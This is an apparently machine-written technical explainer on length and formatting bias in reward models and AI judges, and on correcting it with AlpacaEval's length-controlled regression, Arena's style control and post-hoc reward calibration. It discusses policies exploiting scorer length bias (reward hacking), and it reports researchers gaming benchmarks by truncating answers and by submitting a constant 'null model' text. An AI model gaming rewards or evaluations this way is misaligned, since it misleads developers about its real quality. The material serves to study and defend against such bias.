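# Correcting length and style bias in rewards: subtracting a fitted effect afterwards or training with a bias model

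## Length and style bias in reward models and AI judges

A reward model is a language model that gives an answer a single score. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another AI system has marked the better one. An AI judge is an ordinary language model, without that training, prompted to score or compare answers. Developers use both to train and rank chat systems because having people read the answers is slow and expensive. Both often give a higher score to an answer that is longer, or that has more headings and bullet points, even when its content is no better. Length bias is the part of a score that depends on an answer's length and not on its quality. Style bias is the equivalent for formatting.

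Much of the research focuses on two remedies. Post-hoc adjustment estimates the effect of length on scores after they are produced and subtracts it. Joint training adds a second component to the reward model during training, intended to absorb the effect, and discards it afterwards.

### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Developers now run RLHF alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert describes RLHF's role as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify. There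 is usually no answer key for these qualities, so a scorer's mistakes are hard to detect.

The usual link between preferences and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is then

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded winners more probable by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all pairs.

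The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt cancels if it is added to every score for that prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state as a lemma in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two rewards differing by such an amount imply the same preferences. The data therefore don't set a common zero across prompts, and a score of 3 on one prompt may not mean the same as a 3 on another.

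A bonus for length does not cancel, because two answers to the same prompt usually differ in length. The loss also does not distinguish points given for quality from points given for length, so if the preferred answers in the data tend to be longer, a model that rewards length will fit the data better. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, explain that preferred answers tend to be longer because instructions tell annotators to choose the more informative answer, which usually has more words.

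### From a score to a policy

The policy is the language model that developers train, or whose answers they select, to earn a high reward. Reinforcement learning in RLHF usually maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model, normally the policy before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. Two common algorithms for this are proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO trains an extra network to estimate the reward to expect; GRPO drops that network and compares several answers to the same prompt.

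The best possible policy under this objective has a known form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the optimal policy either, because it multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor. A length bonus, however, shifts the policy towards longer answers. If two answers are equally good but one gets 0.1 points extra for its length, then with β at 0.05 the odds in favour of the longer answer rise by a factor of e², or about seven. Real training stops short of this optimum, but a small bias in the score can still become a large one in the policy.

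Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula above for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The policy can then train directly on the preference pairs, with the loss

−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]),

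where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. Any length bias in the pairs passes straight into the policy. A reward model can still play a part, by choosing the winner and loser of each pair.

Best-of-N does not change the model's weights. The developer samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Because the candidates all answer the same prompt, the relevant measure is the within-prompt correlation between length and reward, not the pooled correlation over all answers. The two can differ widely. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 answers to each prompt and scored them with five reward models. Before any correction, the pooled correlation averaged 0.316 in absolute value and the within-prompt correlation about 0.10.

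This can happen partly because reward scores have no common zero across prompts. If a reward model scores every answer to essay prompts high and every answer to trivia prompts low, pooled scores will rise with length because essay answers are longer, even if length makes no difference within either kind of prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that a shift in reward that depends only on the prompt changes the fitted linear effect of a feature such as length, but not the optimal policy. An effect fitted on pooled scores may therefore include differences between prompts that no policy could exploit.

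AI judges are relevant here mostly because leaderboards use them. AlpacaEval has a fixed list of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline model answer each one, a GPT-4-based judge gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised one model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% only by telling it to "give as much detail as possible" instead of to "be concise". They therefore built a version that controls for length.

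### How strong the bias is

The best-known demonstration uses a reward that depends only on length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran PPO on 7-billion-parameter Llama models with three preference datasets: WebGPT (long-form questions with human labels), Stack (technical questions with labels from upvotes) and RLCD (dialogue with synthetic labels). They then replaced the learned reward model with the formula 1 − |length / L − 1|, which peaks when an answer reaches a target of L tokens. Simulated annotators compared each resulting policy with its starting model.

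| Dataset | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% |

The simulated annotators were also language models and may have had a length bias, but that bias cannot fully explain the length-only policy's win rate. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting WebGPT model and kept the longest, those answers averaged 141 tokens, against 118 for the length-only policy, yet won only 48% of comparisons. Training towards length under a KL penalty seems to have changed the answers in other ways. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

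In their other test, which did not depend on annotators, they grouped answers into length bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much of the reward gain from ordinary PPO training remained within bands. It was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest of the gain came from a shift to longer answers.

Those reward models are from 2023, and newer ones behave differently. Fein and colleagues tested four reward models near the state of the art and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model. For each grade-school maths question they prepared an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171 words) and a verbose rewrite of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should rank the concise and verbose correct answers above the incorrect one equally often. The table shows these results and each model's correlation between length and reward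 on two other collections of answers, all before any correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Pooled correlation (RewardBench2) | Within-prompt correlation (AlpacaEval prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 |
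| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The DeBERTa model shows the classic bias towards long answers. It is at chance on the concise answers and gets 84% right when the correct answer is the long one. The four newer models err in the opposite direction, and Fein and colleagues link this to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for verbosity. Yet all four still show a positive pooled correlation, and three of them a positive within-prompt one. Whether these models appear to favour long answers therefore depends on the measure. Correlations on ordinary answers include anything the longer answers do better, while the maths test holds correctness fixed and adds only padding. Giving padded answers a lower score is arguably right, but it becomes a fault when a padded correct answer scores below a wrong one, which is what the test counts.

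Results for judges are just as uneven. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles. The longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs, although the winner and loser differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. After the researchers had every summary rewritten to a tenth of its article's length, the share fell to 57%. The rewriting may also have changed content, so the drop is not a pure measure of bias. By contrast, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of chat questions, but warns against generalising beyond its single rubric and its one way of measuring length differences. GPT-4o-mini was a judge in both experiments. Its bias on MT-Bench was only 0.010, the largest of the 21, yet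 its verdicts on the news summaries were clearly associated with length, so the task and the measure appear to matter as much as the judge.

Formatting has a larger effect than length in some tests. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs with identical content, one in markdown (headings, lists, bold type) and one in plain prose. The bias score, the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, was 0.76, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.40 for four of the judges and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time, while the four strongly biased judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. On padded answers, scores ranged from 0.44 in favour of length for Llama 3.3 to 0.12 against it for Claude Sonnet 4. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models as well as judges and also found a larger effect for formatting than for length.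 The models chose the structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time and the verbose version 60.1%.

### When length deserves credit

A request for a proof or a full comparison of two treatments needs a longer answer than a question about a capital city, and a scorer that ignored this would be less accurate. Soumik also gave the judges complete answers beside mechanically truncated ones. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, including the one that penalized padding. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a method for removing length bias, but leaves open whether the true correlation between length and human preference is zero, and notes that users sometimes explicitly ask for more detail.

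Singhal and colleagues tried to remove length bias from the training data by balancing their preference pairs so that the longer response won as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward went from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Some of that drop may be due to longer responses also winning more often in the evaluation pairs, and some may come from losing information about quality, but we can't tell how much from accuracy alone.

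### Two ways to correct the score

Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread rise?" Answer A explains it correctly in 60 words. Answer B gives the same explanation in 240 words, with headings and a closing summary. A reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 2.6, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives B a 65% chance of winning. (The numbers are invented.)

Post-hoc adjustment corrects a reward model's scores without changing the model. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) assume that a score is the sum of an underlying reward and a bias that depends only on a measurable feature, such as length. The developer fits how the average score changes with length across a large set of scored answers, the calibration data. If 240-word answers average 0.9 points more than 60-word answers, the developer subtracts 0.9 from B's lead. A is then ahead by 0.3 and has a 57% chance of winning.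 A length penalty also subtracts points for length, but a person chooses its size instead of fitting it to data. At 0.001 points per character, a common setting, B would lose about one point for its extra thousand characters, regardless of this reward model's actual bias.

Joint training starts earlier, from the preference data. It trains two components, a main expert and a bias expert, whose combined scores have to predict which answer the annotator preferred. The bias expert is designed so that it will probably pick up length and little else. Suppose the annotator preferred answer B. If the bias expert alone puts B ahead by 0.9, it already gives that choice a probability of 71%, so the training loss pushes the main expert less strongly to favour B. After training, the developer discards the bias expert and keeps the main expert as the reward model. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in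 *Loose lips sink ships*, built such a pair as a product of experts, which combines models by multiplying their probabilities. The separation may be incomplete, because the bias expert can absorb some real quality that goes along with length and the main expert can keep some of the length effect.

The two remedies can be compared by how well they resist exploitation, in which a policy gains reward through a flaw in the scorer without a matching gain in quality. Developers normally test a correction on an audit distribution, a fixed set of prompts and answers. A policy optimised against the corrected reward produces its own answers, the policy-induced distribution, which may look quite different from those in the audit. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the measured effect of length depends on both the reward and the set of answers, so a correction that reduces it to zero on the audit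 distribution may not do so on the policy's answers.

Post-hoc adjustment is easier to audit than joint training. An auditor can plot the fitted curve and compare the adjusted scores with the originals. After joint training, the main expert's treatment of length is spread through its weights, and the component meant to capture the bias may no longer exist.

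## Removing the length effect from judge scores

Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval's win rates for length without changing the judge. They fitted a regression to verdicts the judge had already given, with one term for length, and then calculated the win rate with that term set to zero. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, later used a similar regression to correct for both length and formatting.

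### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

Take a tested model m, the baseline model b and an instruction x, and write y_m and y_b for the two answers. Dubois and colleagues model the probability that the judge prefers y_m as

σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh( (len(y_m) − len(y_b)) / s ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model.

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, s is the standard deviation of the length difference, and φ_m measures how strongly the verdicts on this model vary with length. The tanh function makes the length effect level off as the difference grows. Its value is 0.76 for a difference of one standard deviation, 0.96 for two and 0.995 for three.

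The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than at others. If it is especially good at coding, most models will lose to it more often on coding instructions. γ_x is the instruction's difficulty in this sense, and ψ_m measures how much the tested model's results depend on it. The term's main purpose is to make the other estimates more precise.

A leaderboard with M models and N instructions has 3M + N parameters and M × N verdicts to estimate them from. With 128 models and AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, that is 1,189 parameters and 103,040 verdicts. The calculation has three steps:

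1. Fit one regression to all the models together, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1, and keep only the instruction difficulties γ_x.
2. For each model separately, reuse those difficulties and fit θ_m, φ_m and ψ_m to that model's own verdicts.
3. Drop the length term and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions.

Fitting each model separately keeps existing scores unchanged when a new model is added to the leaderboard. Re-estimating the difficulties for each new entry would be slightly more accurate, but Dubois and colleagues did not think the gain justified constantly updating the leaderboard.

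The corrected win rate is therefore

100 · average over x of σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ).

Suppose a model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the model term is −0.2, φ_m is 0.8 and the instruction term is zero. The log-odds are −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.41, which gives the model a 60% chance of winning. Without the length term the log-odds are −0.2, and the chance falls to 45%. (The numbers are invented.)

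A length correction should preserve two properties of win rates. If m beats b 40% of the time, b must beat m 60% of the time, and a model compared with itself must score 50%. Swapping the two models flips the sign of every term in the regression, including the length term, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The two probabilities therefore add up to 100%, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). When a model is compared with itself, every term is zero, and σ(0) is 50%. Both properties still hold after the length term is removed, whereas dividing a win rate by answer length would generally break both.

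### Comparing models at equal length

Dubois and colleagues treat the corrected win rate as a counterfactual, the rate at which the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Replacing one model with another affects the verdict through the content of the answers and also through their length, which influences the judge whatever the content. Length is therefore a mediator, a variable through which a cause has part of its effect.

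A controlled direct effect is the effect of changing the cause while holding the mediator at a chosen value. In AlpacaEval, the cause is the model, which changes from the baseline to the tested model, and the mediator is the length difference, which is held at zero. Because the baseline scores 50% against itself, the controlled direct effect is the corrected win rate minus 50 percentage points.

The estimate depends on φ_m, which comes from comparing instructions on which the model wrote more than the baseline with instructions on which it wrote less, not from an experiment that lengthened answers without changing anything else. If a model writes longer answers on subjects it knows better, those answers win partly because they are better. φ_m is then too large, and the correction lowers the scores of long-winded models too much and raises those of terse models too much. The instruction term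 reduces this error only to the extent that the same instructions are hard for models in general.

The counterfactual is also somewhat artificial, since a model that had to write twice as much would write different things. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes people want to compare models as if their answers were equally long.

### How much the correction changes

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues prompted six models to be either concise or detailed and compared the win rates before and after.

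| Model | Before: concise | Before: verbose | After: concise | After: verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 6.8% |

The correction greatly narrowed the gap in win rate between concise and verbose prompts for GPT-4 Turbo, the example usually given, and for Mixtral. The gap narrowed by only two or three percentage points for the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and it widened for GPT-3.5 and Alpaca. This is partly because the correction raised the weaker models' win rates, and the same change in log-odds moves a win rate more near 50% than near zero. Measured in log-odds, the gap shrank for every model except Alpaca, falling by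 a third for GPT-3.5 and almost disappearing for Mixtral. Dubois and colleagues summarize the effect with the standard deviation across prompts relative to the win rate, which fell from 25% to 10%.

Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality. The concise prompt included an instruction to keep all the necessary information, but the models may not always have followed it.

The correction also changed the leaderboard's order. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were 44% shorter than the baseline's on average, rose from a win rate of 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM, an open model whose answers were 23% longer than the baseline's, fell from 33.2% to 29.7% and lost eight places. Proprietary models generally gained, and the models that fell furthest were open ones trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues think this is consistent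 with developers of open models having exploited the judge's length bias.

The new order agreed better with Chatbot Arena. Across the 38 models on both leaderboards, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for that improvement was 0.07, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. Arena's operators later found that its voters also favour longer answers, so agreement with them doesn't prove that the length effect is gone. The improvement may mean that the AI judge had been giving length more weight than people do.

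### Gaming the correction

The method estimates φ_m separately for each model, so whoever submits the answers can influence the estimate. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The shortened answers lost almost every time, so the fitted length effect was very large, and removing it turned many of the losses into predicted wins. The edited outputs had a raw win rate of 3.7% and a corrected win rate of 25.9%.

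Their defence was a weak regularisation penalty on large values of φ_m, which makes the fit attribute poor results to the model term first and only the remainder to length. The corrected win rate of the doctored outputs fell to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure, while the scores of ordinary models barely changed. But the four GPT-4 versions on their published list all had corrected win rates of 30.2% or more with their full answers, so a cheater would have lost points by truncating them.

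They ran the same test on two other corrections. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for instructions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for instructions where it is shorter. The length-normalised win rate is the raw win rate divided by a logistic function of the average length difference.

| Metric | Points gained by truncation | Variation across prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
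|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Normalised | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Controlled (the regression) | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

Balancing fails badly because, after truncation, the group of longer answers contains only good ones, and they make up half the score however few there are. Normalising is less vulnerable to truncation than the regression. Dubois and colleagues still preferred the regression because it estimates a well-defined quantity, can still be read as a win rate and does better on the other two measures.

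Later that year, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated a more serious failure in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. They submitted a "null model", which returns the same text whatever the instruction. People would never prefer such a text to a real answer, but the AlpacaEval judge gave the null model a raw win rate of 76.9%, and the length correction raised this to 86.5%. The best verified model at the time had a corrected win rate of 57.5%. The correction raised the win rate of an earlier version of the text even more, from 59.5% to 76.8%.

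The judge's mistake was unrelated to length bias, so a length correction could not be expected to catch it. The correction made the result worse because, as Zheng and colleagues note, the text was short. The regression had no sound basis for giving it extra credit for brevity. Since the text never changes, the length difference varies only with the baseline's answers, and φ_m can't be used to tell how the judge would have treated a longer version.

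### Style control on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, now simply called Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A Bradley-Terry regression then turns the votes into one strength per model. Style control comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024); LMSYS was the research group that ran the site at the time. It adds four features to the regression:

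P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ ).

The β's are the models' strengths. The z's are differences between the two answers in the number of tokens, markdown headers, bold elements and lists. For each feature, LMSYS divide the difference by the sum, (A − B) / (A + B), and then normalise it so that the coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so before normalisation a gap of 20 tokens has a size of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

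The regression estimates all the β's and γ's together, and the style-controlled leaderboard ranks models by β alone. This compares models as if their answers were equally long and equally formatted, which is the same idea as setting the length term to zero in AlpacaEval.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer. A language model classified the tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The table gives the length and formatting coefficients for each version.

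| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown (2024) | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only (2024) | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only (2024) | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Length, markdown, emojis and tone (2025) | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

Length has by far the largest effect in Arena's data. One unit of normalised length difference raises the chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 56%, while one unit of list difference raises it to just under 51%. In some of the tests described earlier, AI judges and reward models reacted more to formatting than to length. The results aren't directly comparable, because those tests used rewritten answers and Arena's coefficients come from models' unedited answers.

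Such regressions can attribute to one feature the effect of another that was left out. In the second row of the table, where LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, presumably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. The length coefficient may also be too high, if longer answers are better in ways that nobody measured. LMSYS give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and better. They describe the analysis as observational and mention randomised trials as a future step.

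Controlling for style changed the ranking. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. In the 2025 version, a very positive tone helped slightly (0.029), a negative tone hurt (−0.043), and emojis made almost no difference. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and Claude 3.7 rose.

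Arena uses the same γ's for all models, whereas AlpacaEval has a separate φ_m for each one. The truncation trick should therefore work less well on Arena, because one model's answers have little influence on a coefficient fitted to votes on all models. The drawback is that shared coefficients assume style has the same effect everywhere. LMArena (2025), as Arena's operator was then called, found the coefficients fairly stable over time on its ordinary text leaderboard. But in August 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operator noticed that style had different effects on answers based on web search, and went back to plain Bradley-Terry as the default for the search leaderboard while it studied them.

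Style control was still in use in 2026. Arena's *FAQ* describes the ranking as a Bradley-Terry model with extra features for style, and Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without it. In October 2026 LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, listed the style-controlled version of the text leaderboard as the default view.

Arena has also extended the method to biases other than style. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. The votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier turns. Before counting these votes in May, Arena added a feature for each bias to the regression. Features like these are easy to add, but only for biases that someone has already noticed.

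Correcting for style also requires deciding what counts as style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard of human votes, which controls for length, markdown and loading time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first without any controls and fourth with a control for length. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second to seventh with a control for loading time alone, and to third with all the controls. Users tended to prefer slower answers. Scale AI suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of more thorough work, but warns that some unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. If the extra thinking improved the answers, controlling for loading time removes some real quality along with the bias.

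### Why neither regression gives a training reward

Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning with GRPO need a reward that distinguishes between several answers to one prompt, all written by the same policy. Neither regression can do this. The corrected AlpacaEval formula depends only on the tested model, the baseline and the instruction, because the individual answer entered the regression only through its length, and the correction removes that term. If a policy explains why bread rises once in 60 words and once in 240, both answers get the same value. GRPO would have no difference to learn from, and best-of-N would choose at random.

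Arena's strength estimates are coarser still, since they don't depend on the prompt either. LMArena's open-source leaderboard package returns a rating and a confidence interval for each model. This is what a leaderboard needs, but it can't be used to rank a policy's own answers against each other. The estimates would also go out of date during training, because every update produces a slightly different model.

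A developer could still use the length term to correct individual verdicts. Each AlpacaEval verdict is a probability, so the developer could convert it to log-odds and subtract φ_m · tanh(…) for that answer. In the invented example above, this would turn a 60% verdict into 45%. Dubois and colleagues say their correction could be used in RLHF, but leave this to future work. A developer who tried it would have to run the judge on every sampled answer, and φ_m would have to remain accurate as the policy's answers changed. Huang and colleagues avoid the judge by applying locally weighted regression to a reward model's scores for individual answers.

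## Subtracting a fitted length curve from reward model scores

A reward model scores each answer on its own, so a developer can correct its scores one answer at a time. Huang and colleagues' method, post-hoc reward calibration, fits a curve of average score against length and subtracts the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's score. Fitting the curve requires only a batch of scored answers and no human labels. Calibrating 300,000 answers takes about 30 seconds on a single CPU.

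### What the method assumes

The starting point is a sum:

r(x, y) = r\*(x, y) + b(len(y)).

Here r is the reward model's score, r\* is the underlying reward, and b is a bias that depends only on the answer's length in characters. For two answers y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, the difference in score is the difference in underlying reward plus b(len(y₁)) − b(len(y₂)). The scores give only this total, so separating the two parts requires assumptions of independence, density and continuity.

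Independence matters most. It requires the expected true lead to be zero whatever the two lengths are:

E[ r\*(x, y₁) − r\*(x, y₂) | len(y₁) = ℓ₁, len(y₂) = ℓ₂ ] = 0, for every ℓ₁ and ℓ₂.

When a 60-word answer is paired with a 240-word answer, the longer one may be better in some pairs and worse in others, but the method assumes that these differences in quality average to zero. It therefore counts any average difference in the scores as bias, which is why it needs no labels. If longer answers really are better on average, the curve includes that difference, and subtracting the curve removes it along with the bias.

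The density assumption is that the calibration data contain enough answers near every length. The continuity assumption (formally, Lipschitz continuity) is that the bias changes slowly with length. If two answers differ in length by δ characters, their biases differ by at most K·δ, for some constant K. Under both assumptions, a developer can estimate the bias at 1,000 characters from answers of 950 and 1,050 characters.

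The independence assumption concerns answers to the same prompt, but the curve is fitted to answers from all prompts together. As in the earlier example of essay and trivia prompts, the pooled curve can rise with length even if the assumption holds within each prompt. The method therefore also requires a prompt's typical score to be unrelated to the length of its answers. This matters for best-of-N, which chooses among answers to the same prompt. In that setting, Fein and colleagues later found that the method nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between score and length but not the correlation within prompts.

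### From a local average to a fitted curve

The simplest estimate of the bias is a local average. To correct a pair, the developer averages the scores of all answers within d characters of the first answer's length, then does the same for the second. The developer subtracts the difference between these averages from the first answer's score lead over the second. Huang and colleagues set d to a quarter of the average length difference between paired answers, and leave a pair uncorrected if it has fewer than ten neighbours.

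The choice of d is awkward. A narrow window holds few answers and gives a noisy average, while a wide one mixes answers whose biases differ. Data are also usually dense at some lengths and thin at others, so no single d suits the whole range. The main version of the method uses robust locally weighted regression instead, a standard smoothing technique known as LOWESS:

1. For an answer of length ℓ, take the fraction f of the calibration data closest to it in length.
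2. Give each neighbour the weight (1 − (distance / largest distance)³)³. A neighbour at half the largest distance gets a weight of 0.67, and one at nine tenths gets 0.02.
3. Fit a straight line of score against length to the weighted neighbours. Its value at ℓ is the height of the curve, r̂(ℓ).
4. After doing this for every answer, measure how far each score lies from the curve. Multiply its weight by (1 − u²)², where u is that distance divided by six times the median distance, or by zero if u is 1 or more. Refit the curve, and repeat this step three times in all.
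5. Subtract r̂(len(y)) from r(x, y).

The straight line in step 3 allows the bias to change within the window, which a plain average does not. Step 4 stops a few answers with extreme scores from pulling the curve towards them. The corrected lead is

[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] − [r̂(len(y₁)) − r̂(len(y₂))].

### Accuracy on RewardBench

RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. A reward model's result is its average accuracy over the chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning categories. Huang and colleagues used the published scores of 33 reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss to compare the two versions of their method against a length penalty of 0.001 points per character. They also tried applying the penalty before the regression.

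| Correction | Average change (points) | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | +2.18 | +5.97 | −1.76 |
| Local average | +2.29 | +8.34 | −2.73 |
| Local regression | +2.93 | +9.01 | −1.03 |
| Length penalty, then local regression | +3.11 | +9.22 | −1.02 |

The regression alone lowered the accuracy of five models, and the combination lowered the accuracy of four, in each case by about a point or less. The average gain from the regression hardly depended on f, staying between 2.68 and 2.97 for every value from 0.1 to 1.

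The average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.293 to 0.023 with the regression, 0.039 with the local average, and 0.209 with the length penalty. However, the 5,970 answers in this test were also the calibration data. A flexible curve will remove most of the length trend from the scores it was fitted to, so the near-zero correlation shows that the fit worked, but not that the curve would suit other answers.

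A more informative check was how many of a reward model's preferences between paired responses each correction reversed. A good correction should reverse few of them if the model is unbiased. Across models, the share of reversed pairs closely followed the strength of the model's length correlation with the regression (a rank correlation of 0.84), and less closely with the length penalty (0.50).

The accuracy gains need some discounting because choosing the shorter answer on RewardBench is right 60% of the time overall and 90% of the time on hard chat. A correction that takes points away from long answers can therefore raise accuracy just by favoring short ones. Huang and colleagues tested this by multiplying the fitted bias by a constant γ before subtracting it. The best average gain, 3.14 points, came at γ = 1.4, which over-corrects and leaves a preference for short answers.

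The regression doesn't need much data. In a separate test that measured plain accuracy, it gained 2.4 points with 5% of the benchmark, or about 150 pairs, and using half the benchmark did not increase the gain. With 1%, about 30 pairs, it gained 1.3 points. The local average needed much more data and slightly reduced accuracy at the smallest sample size.

The correction worked less well on 46 models trained with DPO, whose implied rewards served as scores. The regression added 1.6 points on average. The local average added 0.7 points on average but cut the accuracy of one model, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, from 71.5% to 49.9%.

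The same procedure can correct for formatting if the developer replaces length with a count of headers, lists and bold strings. Correcting for formatting alone gained 1.86 points on RewardBench. Correcting for length and formatting together gained 2.58, less than the 2.93 for length alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the two features overlap and the distance measure they used wrongly gives both the same importance.

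### Ranking 184 chat models

The second experiment used reward models in place of AlpacaEval's GPT-4-based judge. Eight reward models with a clear length bias scored the answers of 184 chat models to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions, and the Bradley-Terry formula converted the scores into win rates against the baseline. The calibration data were again the roughly 150,000 answers being evaluated.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test with concise and verbose prompts. For the eight uncorrected reward models, the variation in win rate ranged from 21% to 38%. Subtracting the fitted curve reduced it to between 9% and 12%, close to the 11% for length-controlled AlpacaEval.

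The corrected rankings also agreed better with the length-controlled versions of the AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena leaderboards. Agreement with the ordinary Arena ranking of August 2024 rose for six reward models and fell for two. This would be expected if Arena voters give some credit for length and the correction removes all of it.

The method can also correct a judge. Huang and colleagues converted the GPT-4 judge's probabilities to log-odds, fitted a curve of log-odds against the length difference, and subtracted the curve. The rank correlation with the Arena ranking of February 2024 rose from 0.927 to 0.974, and they obtained 0.975 with AlpacaEval's own regression. Their version needs no parameters for individual models or instructions.

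### Training a policy on corrected labels

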